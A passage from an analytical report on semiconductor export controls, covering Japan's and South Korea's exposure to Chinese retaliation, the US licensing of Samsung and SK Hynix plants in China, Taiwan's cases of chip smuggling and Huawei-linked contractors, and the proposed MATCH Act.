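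The two disputes are harder to separate in their effects, because a Japanese carmaker that loses its supply of a Chinese mineral will suffer equally whatever the cause. China also used dual-use controls it had built up during its technology conflict with Washington, and the goods at risk include the kind that Toyota reportedly worried about.

China's reason for retaliating matters to Japan's chip policy, because a threat of retaliation discourages chip controls only if Japan can avoid the punishment by holding back. If China restricts minerals because of Taiwan, Japan loses supplies whether or not it adds new limits on chipmaking tools, and its restraint on servicing those tools has protected it less than Toyota might have hoped. Beijing can still discourage further controls by threatening to add to its existing measures or by offering to lift them.

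### Closer to Washington, or more cautious?

Japan has not responded to China by tightening its controls on chipmaking tools. The programmable-chip rule took effect in February 2026, but METI had announced it in November 2025, before any of the Chinese export bans. Hamamoto found no further chip controls that had taken effect by 6 November 2026. A proposal METI published in October would make small changes, such as redefining a type of oscilloscope.

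The government has sought support mainly on trade. It protested to Beijing and argued that the bans probably break World Trade Organization rules. In May 2026 the G7 trade ministers condemned the use of export restrictions, particularly on critical minerals, to put pressure on other countries. Contact with China on export controls may have weakened, since a METI report records five rounds of talks between January 2024 and September 2025 and none after that. But the report also lists import tariffs imposed by the United States, Japan's ally against Chinese pressure, alongside Chinese export controls among the measures that Japan wants to resolve.

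Washington's truce with Beijing gave Japan little protection, since China imposed the January ban while the truce was in force. A Japanese official weighing an American request for stricter controls on chipmaking tools could reasonably ask what help Japan would get if China retaliated again.

There is little public evidence that Chinese pressure has made companies more cautious. Their sales to China have fallen, but Chinese competition and earlier stockpiling explain much of the decline. Private investment in Rapidus is weak evidence of the opposite. In November 2025, METI expected 130 billion yen, and by late February, seven weeks after the first Chinese ban, investors had put in nearly 168 billion.

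## South Korea: memory makers and their suppliers

Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China. Like Japan's Kioxia, they gain when Chinese rivals cannot buy chipmaking tools, but they also need Washington's permission to equip their own Chinese factories. Smaller Korean firms that make tools, parts and materials sell to Samsung, SK Hynix and their Chinese rivals.

### The factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian

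The two main kinds of memory are DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its data without power and is used for storage in phones, PCs and data centres. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips, which both companies make mainly in South Korea.

The shares of output in the table come from 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권*. Details of the NAND upgrades come from 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, which summarizes an October 2026 Reuters report.

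| Factory | Product | Importance to the company | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | About 40% of Samsung's NAND | From about 200 layers to 286 |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 30–40% of SK Hynix's DRAM | To a process one generation newer |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | The only NAND plant of its US subsidiary, Solidigm | From 192 layers to 240 or more |

NAND makers stack memory cells in layers. More layers store more data in the same area, which lowers the cost of each bit. Taller stacks need deeper holes and better etching machines. According to Gulf Times, the Korean plants rely heavily on American companies, including Applied Materials and Lam Research, for these machines. A factory that can repair its old tools but can't buy new ones will keep running, though its chips will gradually become too expensive to sell.

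Samsung aims to raise output of 286-layer chips in Xi'an from 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 to 40,000 in December 2027. Its Chinese rival, YMTC, is close behind. TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, reported in March 2026 that YMTC was already mass-producing 294-layer chips, but the October report described only small volumes of these and said YMTC's main business was in 160- and 232-layer chips.

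Samsung and SK Hynix kept investing in China while the rules tightened. Together they put about 1.5 trillion won ($1 billion) into their Chinese factories in 2025, according to TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026). SK Hynix's equipment spending there grew tenfold that year, with about 90 percent of it at Wuxi. TrendForce reported that some of the equipment came from SK Hynix's plants in South Korea.

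### From a waiver to yearly licences

The American rules of October 2022 covered advanced memory factories in China regardless of who owned them. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output* gives the thresholds as DRAM below 18 nanometres and NAND with 128 layers or more. All three Korean plants make chips beyond those thresholds. Within days of issuing the rules, Washington gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year waiver.

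In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the waiver with validated end user status, which had no expiry date and spared suppliers from applying for a licence for each shipment. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), a notice from the department's export control agency, updated the list of goods that the companies' Chinese units could receive under this status. The Dalian factory had the same status under the name of its former owner, Intel.

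The department announced on 29 August 2025 that it would end this arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) noted that no American-owned factory in China had such a privilege. The agency intended to license what the Korean plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology. Its formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed the three factories' status from 31 December. The bureau expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year and 495 hours of added paperwork, about half an hour per application, so the companies had more reason to worry about delays and refusals than about the paperwork.

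In the end, Samsung and SK Hynix did not have to apply for every shipment. The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported, a day before the status ended, that both companies had approvals covering all of 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026), a factory's US agent obtains the licence on its behalf, and the factory passes the licence number and conditions to each supplier, which enters the number in its export declaration. Exporters can use the system for almost any controlled product except EUV machines and goods restricted for missile or crime control reasons. The everyday procedure is therefore similar to the old one, but the permission lasts a year and limits quantities.

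It is unclear how strictly Washington applies its ban on upgrades. Samsung and SK Hynix confirmed in October 2026 that they were upgrading their Chinese plants and consulting closely with the US government. SK Hynix reportedly has approval to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian. Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment needed for the upgrades Washington had licensed. Some of it may have arrived before the old status ended.

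SK Hynix sought further US permission to expand production in Dalian, China, but was unable to get it. Its subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and wanted the Dalian expansion to help pay for them. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that company executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had seemed eager for the investment, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, maintained that American tools should not be used to expand or upgrade Chinese capacity. The Treasury, which would also have had to waive its limits on investment in China, waited for Commerce's decision.

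Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December, when the licences had still not been granted, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration. One person familiar with the decision said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed.

Permissions for 2027 were still under discussion that autumn. In early November, SK Hynix and the Commerce Department were negotiating a separate licence for the equipment needed just to keep Dalian running, less than two months before the existing licence was due to expire.

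### How a yearly licence binds a company

In 2020, SK Hynix agreed to pay Intel $9 billion for the Dalian business, and it cannot move the factory. A licence that expires every December gives the company a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department and to offer things Washington wants, such as factories in the United States. Samsung has a similar reason to cooperate because of its factory in Xi'an. A permanent exemption would protect SK Hynix's investment and leave it free to oppose the next American rule.

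The licences also give Washington some influence over Seoul. If South Korea let its toolmakers supply advanced Chinese factories freely, American officials could be less generous with Samsung's next licence. The toolmakers would gain from the sales while Samsung bore the consequences, so Samsung would have good reason to ask its government to limit them. There is no public evidence that Washington has made such a threat, and its stated conditions concern what the licensed factories may install.

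This kind of leverage weakens if companies get nothing for cooperating. Solidigm's offer of $45 billion did not get its Dalian plant the tools it needed, at least not in time. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is putting heavy burdens on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Global Times made the same point to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

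Uncertainty also encourages companies to look for other suppliers. In August 2026, Gulf Times carried a report that Samsung and SK Hynix had been evaluating etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for about two years. Three unnamed people said the companies feared that Washington might restrict repairs to Western tools already in their plants. Samsung denied that it had tested AMEC's machines for its Chinese factory or considered doing so, and SK Hynix declined to comment. If the report is right, American controls may be helping a Chinese toolmaker win approval from two of the world's leading chipmakers.

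Beijing has leverage over the same factories. One decree China adopted in 2026 lets it seize or freeze the Chinese assets of companies that help carry out foreign measures against its interests. Another lets it investigate companies that cut off Chinese business partners in breach of normal market principles. 정 points out that the line between ordinary business decisions and violations is unclear. Samsung could lose its tools if it defies Washington, but complying too openly could conceivably lead Beijing to seize its factory.

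### Suppliers with customers on both sides

Samsung and SK Hynix developed alongside a large group of Korean suppliers. Jusung Engineering and Wonik IPS make machines that deposit thin films, and PSK makes machines that strip away used photoresist. Soulbrain and Dongjin Semichem supply chemicals. Most of these companies began by serving the two big memory makers, whose orders rise and fall sharply, and China offered them a second market. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT (which makes DRAM) and YMTC, needed much the same equipment as Samsung and SK Hynix.

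Some suppliers depend on China far more than others. Jusung earned well over half its revenue there in 2024, while firms tied more closely to Samsung earned a much smaller share. Total sales to Chinese-owned chipmakers are hard to work out from trade statistics, because machines shipped to Samsung's plant in Xi'an count as exports to China, just as those shipped to CXMT do.

Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that American officials had asked Seoul to restrict exports of tools and technology for making advanced chips. The request covered logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometres, close to the limits in the American rules. Korean officials were reluctant, partly because Samsung and SK Hynix had plants in China and partly because China was South Korea's largest trading partner. Seoul did not adopt the controls that year. In December, Washington extended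 its own rule to tools from South Korea, which, unlike Japan, got no exemption.

Korean suppliers could still do substantial business in China after that. Washington did not put CXMT on the Entity List that month, so they could keep selling it tools that were not on the American product list. Chinese expansion has also created demand. YMTC is building a third plant in Wuhan and aims to start production there in 2027, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*.

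Chinese competition may worry Korean suppliers more than export controls do. Like Tokyo Electron, most Korean toolmakers make the kinds of machine in which Chinese competitors are strongest, and Chinese machines can cost 20 to 30 percent less than those of established foreign firms. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to invest $518 billion at home, according to PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest 518 billion in chip plants*. Orders from those plants can make up for some lost orders in China, although a company like Jusung would need a great many of them.

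### The ban on selling HBM to China

The American rules of December 2024 also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A stack needs a licence if its data transfer rate divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, introduced in 2022, transfers about 819 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which works out to more than 7. Every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit.

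The restriction applies to HBM stacks sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the rules for processors apply instead. Korean HBM could therefore still reach China inside any processor that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell there, but Huawei could no longer buy stacks for its own processors.

Samsung had the most to lose from the U.S. rule restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies, including Huawei, were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. SK Hynix was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia and had little direct business in China. Micron had stopped selling HBM in China in 2023, so the rule cost it almost nothing and took sales from a competitor.

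The loss does not seem to have held Samsung back for long. Demand from other customers grew so fast that Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

The ban could do more harm by giving Chinese memory makers a market of their own. Chinese designers of AI processors still need HBM, and they now have a strong reason to buy it from a local firm, even if the local product is worse. YMTC plans to use half the capacity of its new plant for DRAM, which it has not mass-produced before, and to work with another Chinese company on HBM. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese HBM to trail the latest products from Samsung and SK Hynix but thinks it may be good enough for AI systems in China.

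### Do memory makers want tighter controls on tools?

In theory, this competition should give Korean memory makers and their suppliers opposing interests. Samsung and SK Hynix have already lost the right to sell HBM to Chinese customers, so they would benefit if CXMT and YMTC struggled to buy the tools for making it. Korean toolmakers, however, would lose those two companies' orders.

Market shares show why the memory makers might want tighter controls on their rivals. The table gives shares of NAND sales in China, which 권 takes from the research firm Omdia. The last row is the remaining share.

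| | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% |
| Others | 16% | 11% |

Samsung and SK Hynix together lost 5.5 percentage points, about half of what YMTC gained. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports the view that stricter American rules would burden the two companies' plants in China but could help them by delaying their Chinese rivals.

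The companies' statements clearly show that they want permission to equip their own plants, but that is only half of the theory. Samsung told Reuters that its work in Xi'an would meet growing demand from customers, including American ones. It also said the work would not add capacity, which is the assurance Washington's policy calls for. In the statements Reuters collected about the upgrades, neither company asked for tighter limits on its rivals.

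The memory makers' silence is weak evidence that they don't want limits on Chinese competitors. A company with a factory in Xi'an or Wuxi would take a serious risk by publicly asking a foreign government to cut those competitors off, and it would also annoy its own suppliers.

Prices help explain why the conflict has stayed quiet. From late 2025, AI data centres caused a shortage of memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix reported record profits even as YMTC took market share from them. Extra Chinese supply brought prices down somewhat, but companies that could sell everything they made had little reason to oppose it. The shortage also made their Chinese factories more valuable, so it probably gave them more reason to lobby for their own licences than against their rivals.

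That changed in November 2026, when NAND prices fell across all product lines. TrendForce, whose figures The Korea Times reported, expects supply to exceed demand in 2027 because Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders. If the theory is right, falling prices should make Samsung and SK Hynix more interested in controls on their rivals' tools, and their suppliers should resist those controls harder because Samsung and SK Hynix will be buying less from them too.

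New controls might also come too late to help much. Three people told Nikkei Asia, whose report KrASIA carried, that YMTC had largely overcome existing controls by finding ways to make its chips with less advanced machines. Older machines are harder to restrict because factories also use them to make ordinary chips. Limits on servicing machines might slow YMTC more, but Samsung and SK Hynix fear that such limits would affect their own plants.

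### Seoul's own controls

South Korea requires approval for exports of its national core technologies and prosecutes people who take them abroad. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT. The government has been much slower to restrict sales of chips and tools. Allen and Goldston noted that by March 2025 it had not used its broader 2024 powers on advanced chip technology.

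Fear of Chinese retaliation is one plausible reason. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, Beijing discouraged group tours to the country, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by about half the next year. Chinese authorities closed dozens of supermarkets owned by Lotte, a Korean retailer that had provided land for the system, and Lotte later gave up most of its stores in China. In October 2025 China sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of helping a US investigation of Chinese shipping. China later suspended the sanctions.

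The missile dispute did little harm to Korean chipmakers. South Korea's total exports to China rose in 2017, helped by strong demand for memory that Chinese factories could not get elsewhere. China's need for their products gave Samsung and SK Hynix some protection, but they have less now that YMTC is the largest NAND supplier in the Chinese market.

South Korea was much bolder in controlling exports to Russia than to China. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it gradually extended its controls on Russia to more than a thousand kinds of goods, many of them ordinary industrial products. This suggests that a lack of administrative capacity is not the main reason for its caution over China. But Russia was a far smaller market and had much less power to retaliate, so the comparison cannot separate fear of Chinese retaliation from the wish to keep selling to China.

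Seoul often blocks transfers of memory know-how to Chinese companies when doing so benefits Korean companies, even though this also displeases Beijing. Fear of retaliation probably makes Seoul more cautious, but commercial interests seem to determine where it is cautious.

Washington's rule has also made it easier for Seoul to do nothing. Korean HBM and the most sensitive Korean tools already need American licences. A Korean law covering the same goods would add little pressure on China, and Beijing could blame Seoul for it. South Korea could instead follow the Netherlands, which took back decisions on ASML's older machines from Washington in 2024 by requiring its own licences. Korean toolmakers might then have the same defence as ASML under China's new decrees.

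## Taiwan: TSMC, smaller suppliers and server makers

In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list, a step South Korea has avoided. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had found no American ally that had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies in this way.

Taiwan has unusually strong reasons to cooperate with Washington. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's, and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and for possible help against a Chinese attack. Most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement or most other export control groups. It models its control list on the EU's but has no say in what the EU's list includes. Washington negotiates with Taipei directly, most recently over a trade agreement signed in February 2026.

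Fear of Chinese retaliation probably restrains Taiwan less than it restrains Japan or South Korea. Beijing claims the island as its own territory and puts military pressure on it regardless of its chip policy, so Taipei can't expect much goodwill for limiting its export controls. China also needs what Taiwan sells. Chips and electronic components make up more than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to China, according to Yam News' *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026).

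Individual companies and people are easier for China to target. In October 2023 Chinese authorities began tax and land-use inspections at Foxconn while its founder, Terry Gou, was running for president of Taiwan. A researcher quoted by Yam News warned that Taiwanese engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could have trouble leaving China if the two sides' rules conflict.

### Different customers, different interests

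The table's figures for TSMC and UMC come from the companies' own reports. TSMC classifies revenue by where the customer has its headquarters, so revenue from a chip made for Nvidia counts as North American wherever the chip ends up.

| Companies | Business | Customers | Effect of tighter controls on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Advanced chips | About three-quarters of revenue from North America, less than a tenth from China (2025) | Few lost sales, and a weaker SMIC |
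| UMC | Older chips | About a quarter from North America, more than 60% from Asia-Pacific, including Taiwan and China (2024) | Depends on whether they cover tools for older chips |
| Engineering and chemical firms | Building and supplying chip factories | Chipmakers in Taiwan and China | Lost customers |
| Foxconn, Quanta | Servers built to order | Mainly large American cloud companies | More checks, few lost sales |
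| Gigabyte, Asus | Servers under their own brands | Many smaller buyers; South-East Asia is 20–25% of Gigabyte's server business | Delayed or lost orders |

TSMC can afford to comply with American export controls. In 2019 Chinese customers provided about a fifth of its revenue, including 14 percent from Huawei alone. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of the controls, but its revenue still grew by about a quarter that year. Defying Washington would hurt it far more than complying, because its factories run on American machines and its largest customers are American. Its plant in Nanjing also needs a yearly American licence, as does Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

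UMC has gained less from the controls. It mostly makes chips at 22 nanometres and above, and the 2023 limits on advanced tools left Chinese companies free to spend heavily on factories for those chips. A ban on tools for older chips would help UMC much more, but it has factories in Xiamen and Suzhou, so asking for such a ban publicly would be risky. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. The case concerned memory technology taken from Micron for a project with the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua.

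Gigabyte and Asus have many more customers than Foxconn and Quanta, and know some of them only through a distributor. A smuggler posing as a small data centre in Malaysia would find it easier to buy from Gigabyte or Asus than to divert a machine that Foxconn had built for Microsoft.

### Contractors at Huawei-linked factories

In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip factories linked to Huawei in southern China. At a construction site in Shenzhen, its reporters read the names of workers' employers off their safety vests. According to an excerpt on the website OODA Loop, the names included a unit of Topco Scientific, which resells chip materials, and a subsidiary of L&K Engineering. At another site the reporters found workers from a subsidiary of United Integrated Services, a construction specialist. The fourth company, Cica-Huntek, had announced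 on its website that it would build chemical supply systems for two Chinese chipmakers.

A chip factory needs filtered air, extremely pure water and a steady supply of corrosive chemicals before any lithography machine can run. These contractors had learned to provide them by building factories in Taiwan. A Bloomberg journalist quoted by Taiwan News said the contractors were relatively small but had been integral to Taiwan's chip industry.

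All four denied wrongdoing. Topco said that it had worked only on wastewater treatment for Pengxinwei, a Huawei affiliate, and that the project dated from early 2022, before Pengxinwei was on the US Entity List. United Integrated Services denied any direct involvement with Huawei and said its contract with a company called SwaySure was to modify the interior of a plant. Both accounts appear in 3DTested's *Taiwanese Companies Deny Helping Huawei Produce Chips*.

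Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, also described the work as low-end, citing waste water handling as an example. Her ministry nevertheless opened an investigation into whether the companies' activities in China matched the investments it had approved. If they did not, the maximum fine was T$25 million, or about $780,000, according to TechCentral. The ministry had a month to produce a preliminary report, according to the South China Morning Post.

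Investment approval was an awkward tool, but Taiwan had few others. Its export control law does not cover services, and these companies worked largely through subsidiaries in China, which could hire local workers and buy local pipes without anything leaving Taiwan.

### TSMC-made dies in Huawei's processor

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. According to reporting by The Wire China that Allen and Goldston cite, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo bought the chips from TSMC and passed them on to Huawei. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

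TSMC told the US Commerce Department about the discovery and stopped supplying Sophgo. Reuters reported that in November the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers.

By then Huawei already had a large stock of dies. In March 2025 Gregory Allen reported for CSIS that government officials had put it at more than two million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so the stock would be enough for about a million processors if every die worked. TechInsights later found TSMC-made dies in several 910C samples too, along with an older type of high-bandwidth memory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

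TSMC warned investors in its next annual report that a foundry has limited knowledge of who will end up using its chips. That is true, and a customer can lie about its buyers, but a foundry does see the design. The 910B appears to exceed the performance threshold in the American rules, so TSMC should have questioned an order for this kind of chip even if it believed that Sophgo wanted it for itself.

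The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, puts more of this burden on the foundry. It presumes that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI processor, unless Washington has approved the designer or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The department put Sophgo on the Entity List the same month.

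Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced a penalty since, though it has fined other allied companies over Huawei. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei without a licence between 2020 and 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). TSMC is harder to punish because Nvidia and Apple have no comparable alternative manufacturer and Washington wants it to keep building factories in Arizona.

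Allen and Goldston give two more examples of Chinese companies getting advanced technology through Taiwan. The first, a TSMC-made 5-nanometre chip in a Huawei laptop, is weak evidence of a breach because the chip probably dates from 2020, before the cut-off. In the second, more worrying case, DSET, a think tank funded by Taiwan's government, found that the Chinese company Bitmain had employed engineers in Taiwan who worked remotely and helped it design controlled AI chips, which TSMC then made and ASE packaged. Taiwan's rules on travel by chip engineers did not stop them because none of them had to move to China.

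### Huawei and SMIC on Taiwan's list

The June 2025 update to Taiwan's export control list added 601 organisations and people from Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China, bringing the total to 10,844. Officials mainly follow the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

Accounts differ on what Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC covers. The Star's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025) reported that Taiwanese companies would need approval before exporting any products to the two firms. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods export entity management list* describes a duty on exporters of strategic high-tech goods. According to *Taiwan places export controls on Huawei and SMIC*, Bloomberg expected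 the listing to cut the two firms off from Taiwanese plant-construction technology, materials and equipment.

The burden therefore fell mostly on smaller suppliers. TSMC had already given up Huawei as a customer, and both TSMC and UMC compete with SMIC. Taipei could satisfy Washington without asking its most important company for anything new, which must have made the decision easier.

The list also leaves gaps that matter for the contractors. It does not let Taiwan control services or what a Chinese subsidiary buys locally. A company that runs a factory can have close links to Huawei without belonging to it, so officials would have to identify and list each such company. In August 2026 a Taiwanese researcher urged the government to look for gaps by reviewing companies that Washington had listed before 2022, without automatically copying every American decision, according to Focus Taiwan's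 *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026).

### Smuggled servers

As of June 2026, selling AI chips to China without permission was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn a seller about American rules, but prosecutors could bring charges only if the seller had broken some other law. In May they made their first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers, on charges of falsifying documents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

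In August prosecutors in Keelung, a port city, charged nine people, among them one from Nvidia and two from the American server maker Super Micro. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counted eight. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account of what happened to 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips:

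| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to mainland China | 8 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 |

Some of the defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, and some created fake websites. Purchases of more than eight high-end servers require a visit to the customer. Exactly eight went through the Japanese route, though that may be a coincidence. Prosecutors called a manager at Nvidia the "key figure" because he had authorised the release of the chips. They asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison for him and three others. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

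If each server held the usual eight, about 590 processors reached China. A B300 is roughly three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the smuggled servers had about as much computing power as 1,800 910Cs. Huawei obtained enough dies through Sophgo to make several hundred times that many.

Taiwan has been preparing a ban that would cover every customer in China, as the American rules do. Its export law already includes controls on some wafer-making equipment that apply specifically to China, and officials could add AI chips above a set performance level. Prosecutors could then charge smugglers with the export itself. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry also planned to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule, under the February trade agreement.

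In December 2026 the ministry was still reviewing the wider controls and discussing them with companies. Stan's *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (2026) reports that the ministry had held 18 sessions that year to remind businesses of the rules and the need to check their buyers, and that several more smuggling cases were under judicial investigation. Taiwan's leaders are uneasy about restricting chip sales. In 2025 they limited chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's office there, then lifted the limits after two days. Chinese state media have attacked the planned ban, and Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) quoted a complaint in Taiwan's press that the ban would raise companies' compliance costs.

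American rules and Nvidia's own decisions have affected server makers sooner than Taiwanese law has. In November, after Washington tightened its licensing rules, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Gigabyte held back some orders for the region while it waited for licences, but told reporters that demand had not fallen. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were still assessing the effect on their deliveries.

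On 4 December Nvidia disclosed that it was rechecking some shipments in Taiwan and that its board was investigating whether anyone had broken export rules. NOWnews' *輝達傳急令台廠暫停出貨* (2026) carried a report that Nvidia had asked Asus and Compal to pause shipments. Both companies said their operations were normal. Taiwan's main share index fell 5.1 percent on the next trading day. Losing its supply of Nvidia chips would hurt a server maker far more than any penalty a Taiwanese court could impose.

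### Tougher on leaks than on sales

Like South Korea, Taiwan has protected its chipmakers' technology more strictly than it has policed sales to China. In 2022 it created a list of core technologies that includes methods for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, and it began to review trips to China by people who work with them. The law protects TSMC from companies in friendly countries as well as from Chinese ones. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data, twice the longest sentence prosecutors sought in the Keelung case.

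But the government's interest in TSMC also gives it a reason to tighten the rules on sales. TSMC depends on American customers, and another scandal like the one involving Sophgo could bring heavy penalties or new American restrictions on TSMC's factories.

### Why small firms comply less

Small suppliers might sell to restricted Chinese buyers because they gain more from the sales than TSMC would, or because officials cannot keep track of so many companies. The contractors' case points to the suppliers' interests rather than weak monitoring. Anyone who wanted to know about the work could have found out, since the contractors' workers wore company names in the street and Cica-Huntek advertised its contracts. But Chinese chipmakers were good customers, no Taiwanese rule clearly forbade the work, and the largest fine was probably small compared with a contract to equip a chip factory.

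The evidence is skewed because it includes only sales that came to light. A small chemical firm that ships through a trading company in Singapore may never appear in the news, and Taiwan may have many such firms. Poor oversight could therefore matter more than the known cases suggest.

When officials and companies failed to see what was happening, it was usually because they didn't know who the real buyer was. TSMC is probably the most closely watched company in Taiwan and had strong reasons to comply, yet its factories supplied Huawei with far more computing power than the servers in the Keelung case provided. The accused in that case included employees of large companies, who may have stood to gain personally from sales that put their employers at risk. Toshiba Machine's managers were in a similar position in 1981.

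These failures need different remedies. Higher fines and a law that covers services would give contractors a reason to refuse Chinese work. Foundries and server makers need better ways to find out who their customers really are. American proposals to track chips after sale could help with that, but they would not stop a company from building clean rooms for Huawei.

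## The MATCH Act: an attempt to make allies align

The United States has so far negotiated controls on chipmaking tools with a few allied governments at a time and let each write its own rules. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give those governments a deadline to match American controls. If any of them missed it, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own rules to companies in that country. As of 8 December 2026, Congress was still arguing over whether to pass the bill as part of its annual defence act.

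### What allies would have to do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, is one of the bill's main authors in the House of Representatives. In June, he proposed adding it to the defence act (Baumgartner, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under this version, American officials would have 90 days after the bill became law to identify the tools and factories that need controls.

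The tools covered by the act are "key chokepoint" machines and components that neither China nor any other listed adversary can make in large numbers and to a comparable standard. The act automatically includes two existing American control categories and, it seems, every DUV immersion machine. Officials would also have to consider adding certain components, including DUV light sources, optics and lasers, and justify to Congress any they left out.

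The factories are mainly Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The text also covers every Chinese toolmaker and plants belonging to restricted companies on an earlier congressional list. ChinaTalk identifies those companies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The text exempts existing plants that non-Chinese companies continue to own and run, such as Samsung's in Xi'an and TSMC's in Nanjing.

Allies would have to adopt a presumption of denial for sales of the listed tools to anyone in China, apart from those exempt plants, and require a licence to service those tools. For the listed factories, they would have to apply the same presumption to any item that American export law can reach, including foreign goods that contain any controlled American parts or any chip made with American technology. Even an ordinary pump with a chip in its controller would probably be covered.

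After 240 days, officials would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted these controls or others with the same practical effect. If any had not, the Commerce Department would have to act, and could use the foreign direct product rule, withdraw allies' existing exemptions, or limit what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components. It would also write to the heads of the foreign companies concerned to explain their obligations and the penalties.

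If an ally matched the American controls later, the US could lift its rules on that ally's exports. But it would have to restore them within 60 days of deciding that the ally had weakened its controls, including through "licensing administration policies or practices". The Dutch government could therefore keep its own licensing system only as long as American officials approved of how the Dutch ran it.

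The bill defines an allied supplier country as any friendly state that makes key tools or their components. The Netherlands and Japan clearly qualify, and South Korea probably does. Germany might too, because Zeiss makes the optics there for ASML's machines.

### From a ban on servicing to a licence

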